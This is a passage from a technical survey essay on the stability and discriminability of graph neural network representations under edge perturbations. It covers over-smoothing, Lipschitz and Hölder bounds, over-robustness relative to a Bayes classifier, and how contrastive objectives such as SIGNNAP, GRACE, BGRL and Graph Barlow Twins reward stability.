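The 1,000 changes on Cora are a lot for a graph with 5,429 edges, but the GCN lost only about two percentage points, and the optimised attack did hardly any more damage than random changes. Almost all the random changes were insertions, because only about one pair of nodes in 675 has an edge to delete. A random draw of 1,000 pairs therefore includes one or two deletions.

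The simplified GIN's loss was probably much larger because, as described at the start of this section, the GIN adds up its neighbours' vectors. Hundreds of new edges around one node can shift that node's vector by an amount that grows with their number, and the second layer passes the full error on to all nearby nodes. The GCN divides by link counts, which limits what any node can receive. In the multilayer bound, this difference appears in the constant $C$, which is 1 for the GCN and about as large as the highest degree in the graph for the GIN. A simplified encoder that uses the GCN's filter but has no $\sigma$ between its layers behaved like the GCN, falling from 80.33% to 77.49%.

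The GCN's small loss does not show that it would withstand a better-informed attacker. Prob-PGD does not use the classifier, and much of the movement it causes may be in directions that don't change the predicted labels. A later section covers attacks that use a model's loss function, and their effects on contrastively trained encoders.

On the molecules, as on Cora, more movement did not always mean lower accuracy. Prob-PGD moved the GIN's representations more than three times as far as random changes did, yet accuracy was higher after the attack (76.6%) than after the random changes (70.5%). The test set has only about 38 molecules, so the difference is two or three molecules, which is within the spread between trained networks. Zhang and colleagues print the same MUTAG figures for a GIN with an extra layer inside each step, so one of the two rows may be a copying mistake, but a third,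 deeper version shows the same pattern with different figures.

The GCN showed the opposite pattern on the same molecules. The random changes that raised its accuracy to 73.2% moved its representations by 2.24. Prob-PGD moved them by 3.09, only 38% farther, but accuracy fell to 42.9%. The budget helps explain this large drop. The main text gives the limit as 5% of the edges, but the appendix sets it at 5% of $n^2$ for a graph of $n$ nodes. Under that rule, a molecule with 18 atoms and 20 bonds could have 16 changes, enough to turn it into a different molecule.

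## Can a representation be stable and still tell nodes apart?

As the first section noted, an encoder that gives every node the same vector is perfectly stable but useless. Dividing any encoder's outputs by a large number brings it closer to this extreme, because it shrinks the distances between nodes' vectors as well as how far each vector moves when the input is perturbed. A small movement is therefore meaningful only relative to those distances.

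A second trivial encoder ignores the edges and computes each node's vector from the node's own features. Changing the edges cannot change its output, and it tells nodes apart if their features differ. However, it loses any information that the edges could have added.

### Over-smoothing

Deep graph neural networks can come close to the constant encoder without being designed to, through the over-smoothing mentioned in the previous section. Each layer mixes a node's vector with those of its neighbours, so the vectors grow more alike. In a three-node path, for example, with a GCN that has a weight of 1 and no $\sigma$, each end node keeps half of its own value in every layer, and both ends receive the same amount from the middle node. The difference between the ends therefore halves with every layer, and about a thousandth of it is left after ten layers.

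*Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?* (Zhang, Higham and colleagues, 2025) describes where this leads in any connected graph. Without $\sigma$, repeated multiplication by the GCN's matrix leaves only the eigenvector for its largest eigenvalue, whose entry for a node with $d_i$ neighbours is proportional to $\sqrt{1+d_i}$. Every node's vector approaches one common vector multiplied by that entry, so only degree still distinguishes the nodes. The vectors all point in the same direction, and a perturbed edge hardly changes that direction in a large graph, so such an encoder would score very highly on a stability test that used only cosine similarity.

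The usual measure of over-smoothing is the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared differences between connected nodes' vectors after correcting for degree. It falls to zero when the vectors align, but also when they all shrink to zero, and it can stay high in a network whose weights enlarge the vectors. Zhang, Higham and colleagues prefer measures based on rank. One of them divides the sum of the squared singular values of the representation matrix by the largest squared singular value. The result is 1 when all vectors lie on a single line, and it doesn't depend on their scale. In trained networks, accuracy and rank dropped together with as few as ten layers, while the energy often did not drop.

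Researchers disagree about whether over-smoothing causes the drop in accuracy. *Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more* (2025) lists 30 papers that treat it as the cause, under the heading of common beliefs. *The Oversmoothing Fallacy* (2025) attributes the drop to vanishing gradients, a general problem in deep networks where the training signal fades before it reaches the early layers. It cites experiments in which repeated averaging without learned weights did little harm. According to *Backward Oversmoothing* (2025), ordinary deep networks could reach a lower loss by counteracting over-smoothing, but training generally fails to find the weights to do so. The two-layer encoders of the previous section are far from the limit, since two layers on the path still leave a quarter of the original difference.

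### Near-twins

A shallow network avoids over-smoothing, but a second limit applies at any depth. Two nodes whose surroundings match out to $k$ steps get the same vector from a network with $k$ layers. Suppose the surroundings of $v$ and $u$ differ by one edge, and changing that edge turns $v$ into $v'$, whose surroundings are exactly those of $u$. Write $f$ for the encoder and $s$ for the largest movement that one changed edge can cause. Then $f(v') = f(u)$, and

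$$\|f(v)-f(u)\| = \|f(v)-f(v')\| \le s.$$

If it takes $m$ changes to turn $v$ into $u$, stability at $v$ means their representations are at most $m\,s$ apart.

The mean-aggregation encoder of the previous section gave the value 1 to a node with four neighbours at 1, and 0.6 once a fifth neighbour at −1 was added. Another node may have had five such neighbours all along. An encoder that never moved a node by more than 0.1 per edge would have to place that node within 0.1 of the node with four neighbours. Identifiability can therefore be required only for nodes whose inputs are far apart. A contrastive loss that pushes two nodes apart regardless of how similar their inputs are may require a separation that stability rules out.

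The same argument applies to labels. If $u$ and $v$ belong to different classes and a classifier gets both right, changing that one edge must change its prediction for $v$. No training method can prevent this without making the classifier get one of the two nodes wrong. Whether the new prediction is an error depends on whether $v$'s class changed along with the edge.

### Stable filters and large eigenvalues

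Gama and colleagues found a conflict between stability and discrimination in graph filters. For example, suppose a graph has eigenvalues 99 and 100, and a task requires telling their two patterns apart. A filter that blocks the pattern at 99 and passes the one at 100 must have a frequency response that climbs from 0 to 1 between them. If every edge weight grows by 1%, the eigenvalues become 99.99 and 101, and the filter now passes the pattern it should block.

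The integral Lipschitz condition excludes such filters. With $C = 1$, a filter's responses at eigenvalues 99 and 100 can differ by at most $1/99.5$, or about 0.01, while its responses at 0.1 and 0.2 can differ by up to 0.67. Gama and colleagues conclude that a linear filter cannot be both stable and discriminative at large eigenvalues.

They argue that a network can overcome this because $\sigma$ mixes the patterns. The smallest example is two nodes joined by an edge, with the Laplacian as the matrix. Its patterns are $(1,1)$, with eigenvalue 0, and $(1,-1)$, with eigenvalue 2. A linear filter can only rescale the signal $(1,-1)$. If $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero, the signal becomes $(1,0)$, which is half of $(1,1)$ plus half of $(1,-1)$. Part of it is now at eigenvalue 0, where the next layer's filters can be steep and still stable. The signal $(2,-2)$ becomes $(2,0)$, which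 has twice as much at eigenvalue 0, so the next layer can tell the two signals apart.

The nonlinearity $\sigma$ cannot separate every pair. It turns $(-1,1)$ into $(0,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$, and both outputs contain the same amount of $(1,1)$. Pfrommer, Ribeiro and Gama (2020), in *Discriminability of Single-Layer Graph Neural Networks*, prove that, under some conditions on the filters and on $\sigma$, two signals that a stable filter bank cannot separate stay inseparable after a single layer exactly when $\sigma$ scales the difference between them by the same factor at every node. In the example, the differences of 2 and −2 become 1 and −1, so the factor is ½ at both nodes. They also prove that $\sigma$ adds nothing if all the filters block the large eigenvalues beforehand, because no components at those eigenvalues remain for it to mix.

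These results establish less than the words "stable and discriminative" suggest. They cover only differences between signals that appear at small eigenvalues. The filter that returns its input unchanged has a flat response, so it is perfectly stable, and it preserves every difference between signals. It cannot isolate a pattern at a large eigenvalue, but that is a narrower limitation than being unable to tell signals apart. The results also compare two sets of features on the same graph rather than two nodes, so discrimination in this sense is not identifiability.

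The argument shows that a stable and discriminative network can exist, but not that training will find one. Gama and colleagues acknowledge that trained filters may not meet their condition, so they added a penalty. In their film-rating experiment, a purely linear filter bank predicted ratings about as well as the two networks did, so there is no sign that the extra discrimination helped. The problem hardly arises for the GCN, because its matrix's eigenvalues have magnitude at most 1, and in that range its filter already satisfies the condition with $C = 1$.

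### Bounds from both sides

Stability limits the distances between representations from above, and identifiability limits them from below. If $d(u,v)$ measures how much the inputs of two nodes differ, the combined requirement is

$$c\;d(u,v) \;\le\; \|f(u)-f(v)\| \;\le\; C\;d(u,v), \qquad 0 < c \le C.$$

The two nodes may come from different graphs, so $v$ can be $u$ after a perturbation. In that case, the right-hand inequality expresses stability. The constant encoder violates the left-hand inequality. An encoder that satisfies both inequalities is bi-Lipschitz. Rescaling its outputs multiplies both constants by the same factor, so the ratio $C/c$ is the quantity to keep small.

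The lower bound can hold only if $d$ is zero between nodes that the network cannot separate in principle. The Weisfeiler–Leman test, a procedure for comparing graphs, identifies these nodes. It gives each node a colour based on its features, then repeatedly updates that colour based on the colours of the node's neighbours. No ordinary graph neural network can separate nodes that always end up with the same colour. *FSW-GNN* (Sverdlov, Dym and colleagues, 2024) uses a distance that is zero for such nodes. To compare two nodes, it represents the surroundings of each as a tree, with neighbours as branches and the neighbours' neighbours as smaller branches. The distance is the smallest total difference between the two trees across all ways of matching them.

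Much of the theory of graph neural networks covers only whether different inputs get different outputs. Sverdlov (2026), in *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks*, points out that outputs count as different whether they are $10^{-1}$ or $10^{-20}$ apart, although later layers can hardly use the smaller difference.

Davidson and Dym (2024), in *On the Hölder Stability of Multiset and Graph Neural Networks*, measure how weak the separation can get. They replace the lower bound $c\,d$ with $c\,d^{\alpha}$, a Hölder bound. With $\alpha = 1$ it is the bound above. With $\alpha = 3$, an input distance of 0.01 guarantees an output distance of only a millionth, times $c$. For some common networks even this is too much to ask, because whatever the weights are, some pair of different neighbourhoods gets the same output. Davidson and Dym therefore take one pair at a time and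 average over random weights $w$. A network is lower-Hölder in expectation if, for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$ at a distance above zero,

$$\mathbb{E}_w\left[\left(\frac{\|f(x;w)-f(x';w)\|}{d(x,x')^{\alpha}}\right)^{p}\right] \ge c^{\,p},$$

where $p$ is normally 2.

Their basic example compares a node whose two neighbours have the values $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ with a node whose neighbours have $-2\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$. A plain sum is 0 for both. If a network instead subtracts a random number $b$ from each value, replaces negative results with zero and then adds, the sums differ only when $b$ is between $-2\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$. Above that range every value becomes zero, and below it none does, so the sums agree. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $b$ drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, 2% of draws separate the nodes. The share of such draws and the size of the difference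 they produce both scale with $\varepsilon$, so the average squared difference is proportional to $\varepsilon\cdot\varepsilon^2$ and its square root to $\varepsilon^{3/2}$. Therefore $\alpha$ is at least 3/2.

Smooth functions such as the sigmoid separate this pair for nearly every $b$, but only by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. They do worse on larger neighbourhoods, where the exponent is at least $n$ for $n$ neighbours.

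Depth makes the problem worse. For a network of $K$ layers that applies ReLU before summing, the exponent is at least $1 + (K+1)/2$. With a smooth activation $\sigma$, it is at least $2^{K+1}$. For three layers, these lower bounds are 3 and 16. At an input distance of 0.1, those exponents correspond to output distances of $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-16}$, up to a constant.

To show this matters in practice, Davidson and Dym built pairs of tree-shaped graphs with the $\pm\varepsilon$ pattern at the leaves and trained networks to tell the two trees in each pair apart. The GCN, the full GIN and GAT, which weights neighbours by learned attention, all scored 50%, which is chance. In theory, though, the GIN can separate any two graphs that the Weisfeiler–Leman test separates, including these.

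Two proposed remedies, SortMPNN and AdaptMPNN, both scored 100%. SortMPNN projects the neighbours' vectors onto a direction, sorts the resulting numbers and takes a weighted sum of the sorted list. In the basic example, the lists $(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$ and $(-2\varepsilon,2\varepsilon)$ lead to sums that differ in proportion to $\varepsilon$, and in general SortMPNN achieves $\alpha = 1$ in expectation. AdaptMPNN always picks $b$ between the smallest and largest neighbour value, so no draw falls outside the useful range. It also passes on those two values and the number of neighbours.

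The analysis covers only networks with random weights, and it concerns representations of whole graphs rather than single nodes. Davidson and Dym only conjecture that training rarely fixes a bad initialization, citing the failures on the trees as evidence. The gain on ordinary data is small. SortMPNN classified 91.0% of the MUTAG molecules correctly and the GIN 89.4%, with a spread of about six percentage points for each.

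Sverdlov and colleagues extend the idea to nodes. Their network, FSW-GNN, also sorts projections, but then treats the sorted list as a curve and records its frequencies, so neighbourhoods can have any size. They prove that its node representations satisfy both bounds for almost every choice of weights, if the network is wide enough and the features are bounded and never all zero. On Cora it was barely more accurate than the GCN (86.4% against 85.8%). The gap was far larger on two small graphs of university web pages where linked pages mostly differ in class (75.7% against 52.2% on Texas, and 81.6% against 45.9% on Wisconsin).

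The theorem establishes only that $c$ and $C$ exist. Sverdlov identifies their size, and how it changes with depth and width, as an open question, so nobody can yet use the theorem to calculate how far changing one edge may move a node's representation. The lower bound also limits stability. It applies to a node and its perturbed copy as well as to two different nodes, so every perturbation that changes a node's tree, including one made by an attacker, must move the node's representation by at least $c\,d$.

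### When should a representation change?

In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) asked how often a "small" perturbation changes a node's true class. This is hard to check on real graphs because inspecting a graph doesn't reveal whether a node still belongs to its class, so they used synthetic graphs of 1,000 nodes in two classes. Each pair of nodes is linked with probability 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they don't, which roughly reproduces the links in Cora. Each node's features scatter around a centre for its class, and $K$ sets how far apart the two centres are.

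Because the process that generates the graph is known, one can calculate the most probable class of a new node from its features, its links and the labels of the other nodes. The Bayes classifier assigns the node to that class, and no other classifier has a lower expected error. A perturbation counts as changing a node's class if it changes the class that the Bayes classifier assigns.

Each link from a node to a neighbour of one class multiplies the odds that the node belongs to that class by $0.63/0.15 = 4.2$. Three neighbours of the same class give odds of $4.2^3$, or about 74 to 1. At $K = 1.5$, typical features multiply the odds by about 3, raising them to 228 to 1. Adding four links to the other class divides the odds by $4.2^4$, or about 311, which makes the other class more probable.

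The table shows how often this happens when an attacker links a new node only to nodes of the other class. The first two columns of results give the accuracy of the best possible classifier, and the last three give the share of nodes whose most probable class changes.

| $K$ | Best accuracy, features only | Best accuracy, features and links | 1 new link | 3 new links | As many new links as old, plus 2 |
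|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.0% | 90.3% | 11.2% | 53.8% | 100% |
| 1 | 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 46.8% | 99.4% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 14.3% | 51.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 9.1% |

When edges carry much of the information, perturbations within budgets that the attack literature considers modest often change the correct answer. Limiting the number of changed edges doesn't prevent this, because most nodes have few edges. Preserving the distribution of edges per node, as Zügner and colleagues require, doesn't prevent it either. Gosch and colleagues point out that repeatedly swapping the endpoints of two edges can rewire the whole graph without changing that distribution.

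"Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning" calls a model over-robust at a node if its prediction is right on the clean graph and stays the same after a perturbation that changes the Bayes classifier's answer. To measure this, the paper counts the edge changes a model withstands, relative to the node's degree, and calculates what share of them came after the Bayes classifier's answer changed. At $K = 0.5$ and with as many new links as the node already had, the share was 30.3% for a GCN. All the graph neural networks tested in the paper were over-robust.

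That figure depends on the attack. It comes from a deliberately weak one, which links the target to the nodes of the other class whose features are most like its own. Such neighbours barely change an average of features, so the GCN's output hardly changes, while the Bayes classifier also takes their labels into account. Under the much stronger attack by Zügner and colleagues, the share fell to 11.4%. Combining the GCN with label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges, lowered the share under the weak attack from 30.3% to 20.9% without reducing accuracy.

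A classifier with a constant output has no adversarial examples, and a network that ignores the edges withstands every edge attack, so both are perfectly robust by the conventional measure. Gosch and colleagues found that, under the weak attack, the graph neural networks were close to the edge-ignoring network in over-robustness. They also found that excluding over-robustness can change how models rank under weak attacks, whereas rankings under strong attacks were consistent. A high robustness score against a mild perturbation may therefore mean only that a model makes little use of the graph.

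The evidence from real graphs is indirect. In Cora-ML, a larger version of Cora, the median node with a single link could gain more than ten links to nodes of another class without changing its GCN prediction. Gosch and colleagues suspect that the most resistant nodes are over-robust, but they cannot confirm it without a Bayes classifier for Cora.

They also prove that accuracy and robustness do not conflict when a model classifies one newly added node. This follows almost directly from their definitions, because if robustness means changing the prediction exactly when the Bayes classifier does, then the Bayes classifier is both perfectly robust and the most accurate. They leave open whether common graph neural networks can represent the Bayes classifier. The result still resolves the problem of nearly identical nodes from different classes, since a change in prediction between them no longer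 counts as an error.

Whether over-robustness is a fault depends on why the edges changed. If someone takes over a social-media account and starts using it differently, its new links are evidence of a real change, and a detector should update its prediction. The fake-news account from the first section, by contrast, keeps spreading false stories while bots connect to it to disguise it. The Bayes classifier assumes that links arise in the normal way, so it would misclassify this account, while a detector that kept its original prediction would be right.

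Later work sought a test that does not need a known Bayes classifier. In *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) note that the method of Gosch and colleagues is hard to extend beyond synthetic graphs. They examined the statistical tests that researchers use instead, which compare properties such as link counts before and after an attack. On Cora, an attacker who took these tests into account could increase the number of edges by more than 10% before any test gave a significant result. They instead trained a network to score how likely each edge is to come from an attack. This makes attacks easier to notice, but it doesn't determine whether a node's class has changed.

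*AHSG* (2024) agrees that neither budgets nor limits on graph properties preserve a graph's meaning, and it instead limits how much a network's hidden representations can change. This assumes that those representations capture the meaning, which is doubtful if the network itself may be over-robust. *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) avoids this problem by choosing tasks whose answers can be computed, such as counting a graph's four-node cycles. Deleting an edge changes the count if the edge belongs to such a cycle and leaves it unchanged otherwise, so a correct network changes its answer in the first case and keeps it in the second.

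## How does a contrastive loss reward stability?

On the synthetic graphs of the previous section, one could calculate whether a perturbation had changed a node's class. This isn't possible on real graphs, where few nodes have labels. Contrastive training instead assumes that random damage to a node's surroundings does not change what the node is, and that any two nodes differ. Researchers make perturbed copies of the graph, called views. Representations of the same node from different views form a positive pair, and representations of two different nodes form a negative pair. A contrastive loss is low when positive pairs are more similar than negative pairs.

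### One training step

Chen and colleagues built their method, SIGNNAP (Stability-Identifiability GNN Against Perturbations), to obtain stability and identifiability from a single loss. An earlier version, called CGNN, appeared when Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Node Representations on Graphs*, first described the approach. It works with any common encoder and needs no labels. Each training step has four parts:

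1. Drop every edge of the graph with probability 0.3, and do this twice, independently, to get two views.
2. Run the same encoder on both views. The anchor node $v_0$ gets the vectors $z_0^1$ and $z_0^2$, which form the positive pair.
3. Pick $K = 1{,}024$ other nodes at random and look up their vectors in a memory bank, which stores a recent vector for every node.
4. Compute the loss, adjust the encoder's weights to lower it, and update the memory bank.

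Training repeats this 5,000 times. The loss is InfoNCE, which for the anchor in the first view is

$$\mathcal L_1 = -\log \frac{e^{z_0^1\cdot z_0^2/\tau}}{e^{z_0^1\cdot z_0^2/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_0^1\cdot z_j^2/\tau}}.$$

The fraction can be read as the probability of picking the anchor's true partner from 1,025 candidates. The temperature $\tau$, here 0.1, controls how sharply that probability changes with differences in similarity. A second term $\mathcal L_2$ swaps the roles of the two views, and the full loss is $\mathcal L_1+\mathcal L_2$.

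Training compares two damaged views of the graph with each other, never a damaged view with the intact graph. In the 2020 version, Chen and colleagues explain that the intact graph may itself contain noise, so it does not supply a true representation to aim for. The two views differ on an edge when exactly one of them has lost it, which happens with probability $2\times0.3\times0.7 = 0.42$. On Pubmed, which has 44,324 edges, they differ on roughly 18,600.

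That version also trained with noise contrastive estimation, an approximation of InfoNCE that classifies each pair separately as positive or negative. The main text of the published article doesn't mention the approximation, but its accuracies on the four data sets that both versions use are identical to the earlier ones, so those results probably come from the approximate loss.

If the vectors can have any length, the loss can fall without the representations becoming more stable. Doubling the length of every vector quadruples all the dot products, which has the same effect as dividing the temperature by four. This lowers the loss if positive pairs already have larger dot products than negative pairs. *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (Wang and Isola, 2020) gives this as the reason for rescaling all vectors to length 1,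 which turns the dot product into the cosine. Chen and colleagues describe their score as a Gaussian kernel, which fits their formula only for vectors of fixed length. The examples below assume length 1.

### What lowers the loss

Suppose that all 1,024 negatives have a cosine of 0 with the anchor and that the positive pair has a cosine of $s$. Each negative then contributes $e^0 = 1$ to the sum, and

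$$\mathcal L_1 = \log\left(1+1024\,e^{-10s}\right).$$

If the negatives instead have a cosine of 0.5 with the anchor, the exponent becomes $-10(s-0.5)$. The table gives the loss in both cases and the distance $\sqrt{2-2s}$ between the anchor's two vectors.

| Cosine $s$ of the positive pair | Distance between its vectors | Loss, negatives at cosine 0 | Loss, negatives at cosine 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
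| 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.07 | 6.93 |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 4.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 2.98 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 2.07 |

With the negatives fixed, the loss falls as the anchor becomes more stable. But the loss depends only on the gap between the positive cosine and the negative ones, so training can also lower it by spreading the nodes out. A perfectly stable node whose negatives have a cosine of 0.5 has a loss of 2.07, about three times that of a node whose two vectors are 0.77 apart but whose negatives have a cosine of 0. An encoder that gives every node the same vector has a gap of zero and a loss of $\log 1025$, or 6.93, which is no better than guessing the partner at random.

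The loss also rewards stability less as $s$ approaches 1. Raising $s$ from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers the loss by 0.54, but raising it from 0.9 to 1 lowers it by only 0.07. At 0.9 the anchor's two vectors are still 0.45 apart, nearly a third of the distance between vectors at right angles. But the positive pair is already so much more similar than the negative pairs that closing the remaining distance hardly changes the probability of picking the right partner. A higher temperature strengthens the reward for this last step. At $\tau = 0.5$, going from 0.9 to 1 would lower the loss by 0.20. Chen and colleagues chose $\tau = 0.1$ because it gave the best classification accuracy on Pubmed, and they did not report how the temperature affects stability.

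The edge-ignoring encoder from the previous section can also achieve a low loss, because all its positive pairs have a cosine of 1 and, if the nodes' features are different enough, its negative pairs can be far apart. A low loss therefore does not show that an encoder makes stable use of the graph. A GCN cannot ignore the edges, because its formula mixes in the neighbours whatever the weights are. But the usual form of GraphSAGE, another of SIGNNAP's encoders, has separate weights for a node's own features and for its neighbours', and training could in principle set the neighbours' weights to zero.

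### Alignment and uniformity

Taking the logarithm of the fraction splits the loss into two terms. With $s_j$ for the cosine between the anchor and negative $j$,

$$\mathcal L_1 = -\frac{s}{\tau} + \log\Big(e^{s/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}\Big).$$

The term $-s/\tau$ pulls the positive pair together. The logarithm mainly pushes the negatives away. Wang and Isola, who worked with images and text, call the two properties that result alignment and uniformity, and they propose a separate measure for each:

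$$\mathcal L_{\text{align}} = \mathbb E\,\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2,\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{uniform}} = \log \mathbb E\, e^{-t\|f(x)-f(x')\|^2}.$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are a positive pair, $x$ and $x'$ are independent examples, and $t$ is a positive constant. On a graph, $x$ and $y$ are two views of the same node, so alignment is stability averaged over nodes and random views. Uniformity corresponds to identifiability and is best when the vectors are spread evenly over the sphere.

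They also prove that the contrastive loss optimises both properties in the limit. As the number of negatives $M$ grows, the loss minus $\log M$ approaches

$$-\frac1\tau\,\mathbb E\,[f(x)\cdot f(y)] + \mathbb E_x\Big[\log \mathbb E_{x'}\, e^{f(x)\cdot f(x')/\tau}\Big].$$

A perfectly aligned encoder minimises the first part of the loss, and a perfectly uniform encoder, if one exists, minimises the second. No encoder can be both on a finite data set, because perfect alignment maps all perturbed versions of a node to the same point, and finitely many points cannot cover a sphere evenly.

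Uniformity requires more than identifiability, since it spreads all nodes apart, including connected ones, and so works against smoothness. The encoder promotes smoothness. *Architecture Matters* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves that graph convolution implicitly lowers an alignment loss between neighbours, because it mixes their vectors.

This may explain what happened when they removed parts of the loss in GRACE, a method much like SIGNNAP. They measured the accuracy of linear classifiers on its representations, averaged over five data sets. Accuracy was 84.9% with the full loss, 83.4% without the positive pairs, and 30.4% without the negatives. An untrained encoder reached 67.2%. Image encoders depend more on the positive pairs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, removing them cut accuracy from 83.5% to 27.5%, almost exactly the level of an untrained network.

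On graphs, the part of the loss that rewards stability added 1.4 percentage points to average accuracy. High accuracy on the clean graph is therefore not evidence that a contrastive method has made its representations stable, because a method can reach nearly the same accuracy without rewarding stability.

### Other contrastive objectives

Deep Graph Infomax (DGI), an early contrastive method for graph neural networks, does not reward stability directly. Veličković, Fedus and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Graph Infomax*, average all node representations of the graph into one summary vector $s$. They then make a corrupted graph by keeping the edges and shuffling the features among the nodes. A trained scoring function $\mathcal D$ receives a node representation and the summary, and should give a high score if the node comes from the real graph and a low one if it comes from the corrupted graph.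 For a graph of $N$ nodes, training maximises

$$\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \mathcal D(h_i,s) + \sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\big(1-\mathcal D(\tilde h_j,s)\big)\right),$$

where $\tilde h_j$ is a representation from the corrupted graph. No term compares two slightly perturbed versions of the same node. If anything, the objective rewards sensitivity, because the encoder has to react when a node's features and surroundings no longer fit together.

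Even the comparison with the summary may matter little. *Rethinking and Scaling Up Graph Contrastive Learning* (2022) reports that the summary vector is almost constant in DGI's official code. The scoring function multiplies the node representation by a learned matrix and the summary, so with a constant summary it scores every node along a single learned direction that separates real nodes from corrupted ones. Surveys such as *Graph Foundation Models* (2025) still describe the summary as a global context for the nodes.

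GRACE, introduced in *Deep Graph Contrastive Representation Learning* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2020), compares nodes with nodes across two views of a graph. It makes each view by removing random edges and setting some feature dimensions to zero for all nodes, at different rates in each view. The loss is InfoNCE, with all other nodes in both views as negatives, or $2(N-1)$ for each node. This rewards stability to missing features as well as missing edges, which makes it harder for the encoder to reach a low loss by ignoring the graph.

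GRACE passes the encoder's outputs through a small extra network, the projection head, before taking their cosine. Linear evaluation uses the encoder's output without the head. The head can learn to discard any part of that output that changes with every perturbation, so the loss can be low even though the representation is unstable. SIGNNAP trains only the encoder, so its loss applies directly to the representations.

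GCA keeps GRACE's objective and changes how often each edge disappears. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Contrastive Learning with Adaptive Augmentation*, argue that an encoder should be insensitive to unimportant edges only. They measure an edge's importance by the average centrality of its two ends, for example their number of links, and take the logarithm $s_{uv}$. The edge is then missing from a view with probability

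$$p_{uv} = \min\left(\frac{s_{\max}-s_{uv}}{s_{\max}-\mu_s}\;p_e,\; p_\tau\right),$$

where $s_{\max}$ and $\mu_s$ are the largest and the average value of $s_{uv}$, $p_e$ sets the overall rate and $p_\tau$ is a cap. Suppose $p_e$ is 0.3, the most central edge has a centrality of 100 and the average logarithm corresponds to 10. An edge between two nodes with two links each then disappears with probability 0.51 (if the cap allows it), and the most central edge never does. Low-degree nodes therefore lose edges most often in training, and they are also the nodes that a single lost edge moves furthest. In return, the loss hardly tests whether the encoder would withstand losing an edge between two hubs.

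The remaining two methods have no negatives, so they need another way to avoid collapse, in which every node gets the same vector. *Large-Scale Representation Learning on Graphs via Bootstrapping* (Thakoor, Tallec and colleagues, 2021) introduced BGRL, which uses two copies of the encoder. The online encoder processes one view and the target encoder processes the other. A small predictor network predicts each node's target representation from its online representation, and the loss is lowest when the cosine between prediction and target is 1. Training adjusts only the online encoder and the predictor, while the target encoder's weights are a slow moving average of the online encoder's.

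A constant encoder would achieve a perfect BGRL loss. Thakoor and colleagues note that training does not minimise the loss over both encoders, because the target encoder is not updated to make prediction easier. The representations did not collapse in their experiments, but the loss itself does not prevent collapse. BGRL rewards stability indirectly, since the predictor has no information about which edges were removed from the other view and can predict only what the two views share. BGRL leaves out negatives mainly to save memory, because comparing all pairs of nodes takes memory that grows with the square of their number. On a network of 34,493 physicists, BGRL needed 5.5 GB, while GRACE ran out of memory on a 16 GB card.

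Graph Barlow Twins builds its protection against collapse into the loss. Bielak, Kajdanowicz and Chawla (2021), in *Graph Barlow Twins*, look at the dimensions of the representations rather than at pairs of nodes. They compute the correlation $C_{ij}$, across all nodes, between dimension $i$ in one view and dimension $j$ in the other, and minimise

$$\sum_i (1-C_{ii})^2 + \lambda\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i} C_{ij}^2 .$$

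The first sum rewards stability, because $C_{ii}$ is 1 only if the nodes vary in the same way along dimension $i$ in both views. A constant encoder cannot achieve this, since a dimension with the same value for every node has no variation to correlate. The second sum stops all dimensions from carrying the same information. However, correlation is unaffected by shifts and changes of scale. If three nodes have the values 1, 2 and 3 in one view and 2, 4 and 6 in the other, the correlation is 1 although every value has doubled.

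### Average views and worst cases

A contrastive loss penalises changes in a node's representation across random views of the graph. Because the loss is an average over those views, it can be low even when some perturbations change the representation greatly. Chen and colleagues write that their model enforces stability, but a low loss does not guarantee it for every perturbation.

Suppose an encoder gives a node with five edges the same vector as long as at least one edge remains, but turns the vector by 90 degrees if all five are missing. Each view loses all five with probability $0.3^5$, about 0.24%, so the two views disagree about 0.48% of the time. With negatives at cosine 0, the loss is 6.93 when the views disagree and 0.05 when they agree. The average is about 0.08, which is lower than the 0.12 of an encoder whose positive pairs always have a cosine of 0.9. Yet an attacker who can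 delete five edges can turn the first encoder's vector for this node by 90 degrees.

A low average loss limits how often failures occur. Suppose the loss averages 0.12 and negatives have cosine 0. A positive pair with a cosine of 0 or less then has a loss of at least 6.93, and InfoNCE is never negative, so at most $0.12/6.93$, or 1.7%, of the sampled positive pairs can have such a cosine. This bound is useful when edges go missing at random at the training rate, but it does not rule out failure when a particular set of edges is missing, because random dropping may produce that set only once in thousands of steps or never.

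The loss is also averaged over nodes, and contrastive training fits some nodes much better than others. In *Provable Training for Graph Contrastive Learning*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023) averaged each node's InfoNCE loss over 500 pairs of views of WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles about computer science. For GRACE, GCA and a third method, ProGCL, the loss varied widely between nodes. The losses of the badly trained nodes were much further from the median than those of the well-trained ones.

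Their remedy replaces the average over views with a minimum. For node $i$ they define node compactness as

$$\min_{G_1,\,G_2}\ \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\left(z_{1,i}\cdot\bar z_{2,i} - z_{1,i}\cdot\bar z_{2,j}\right),$$

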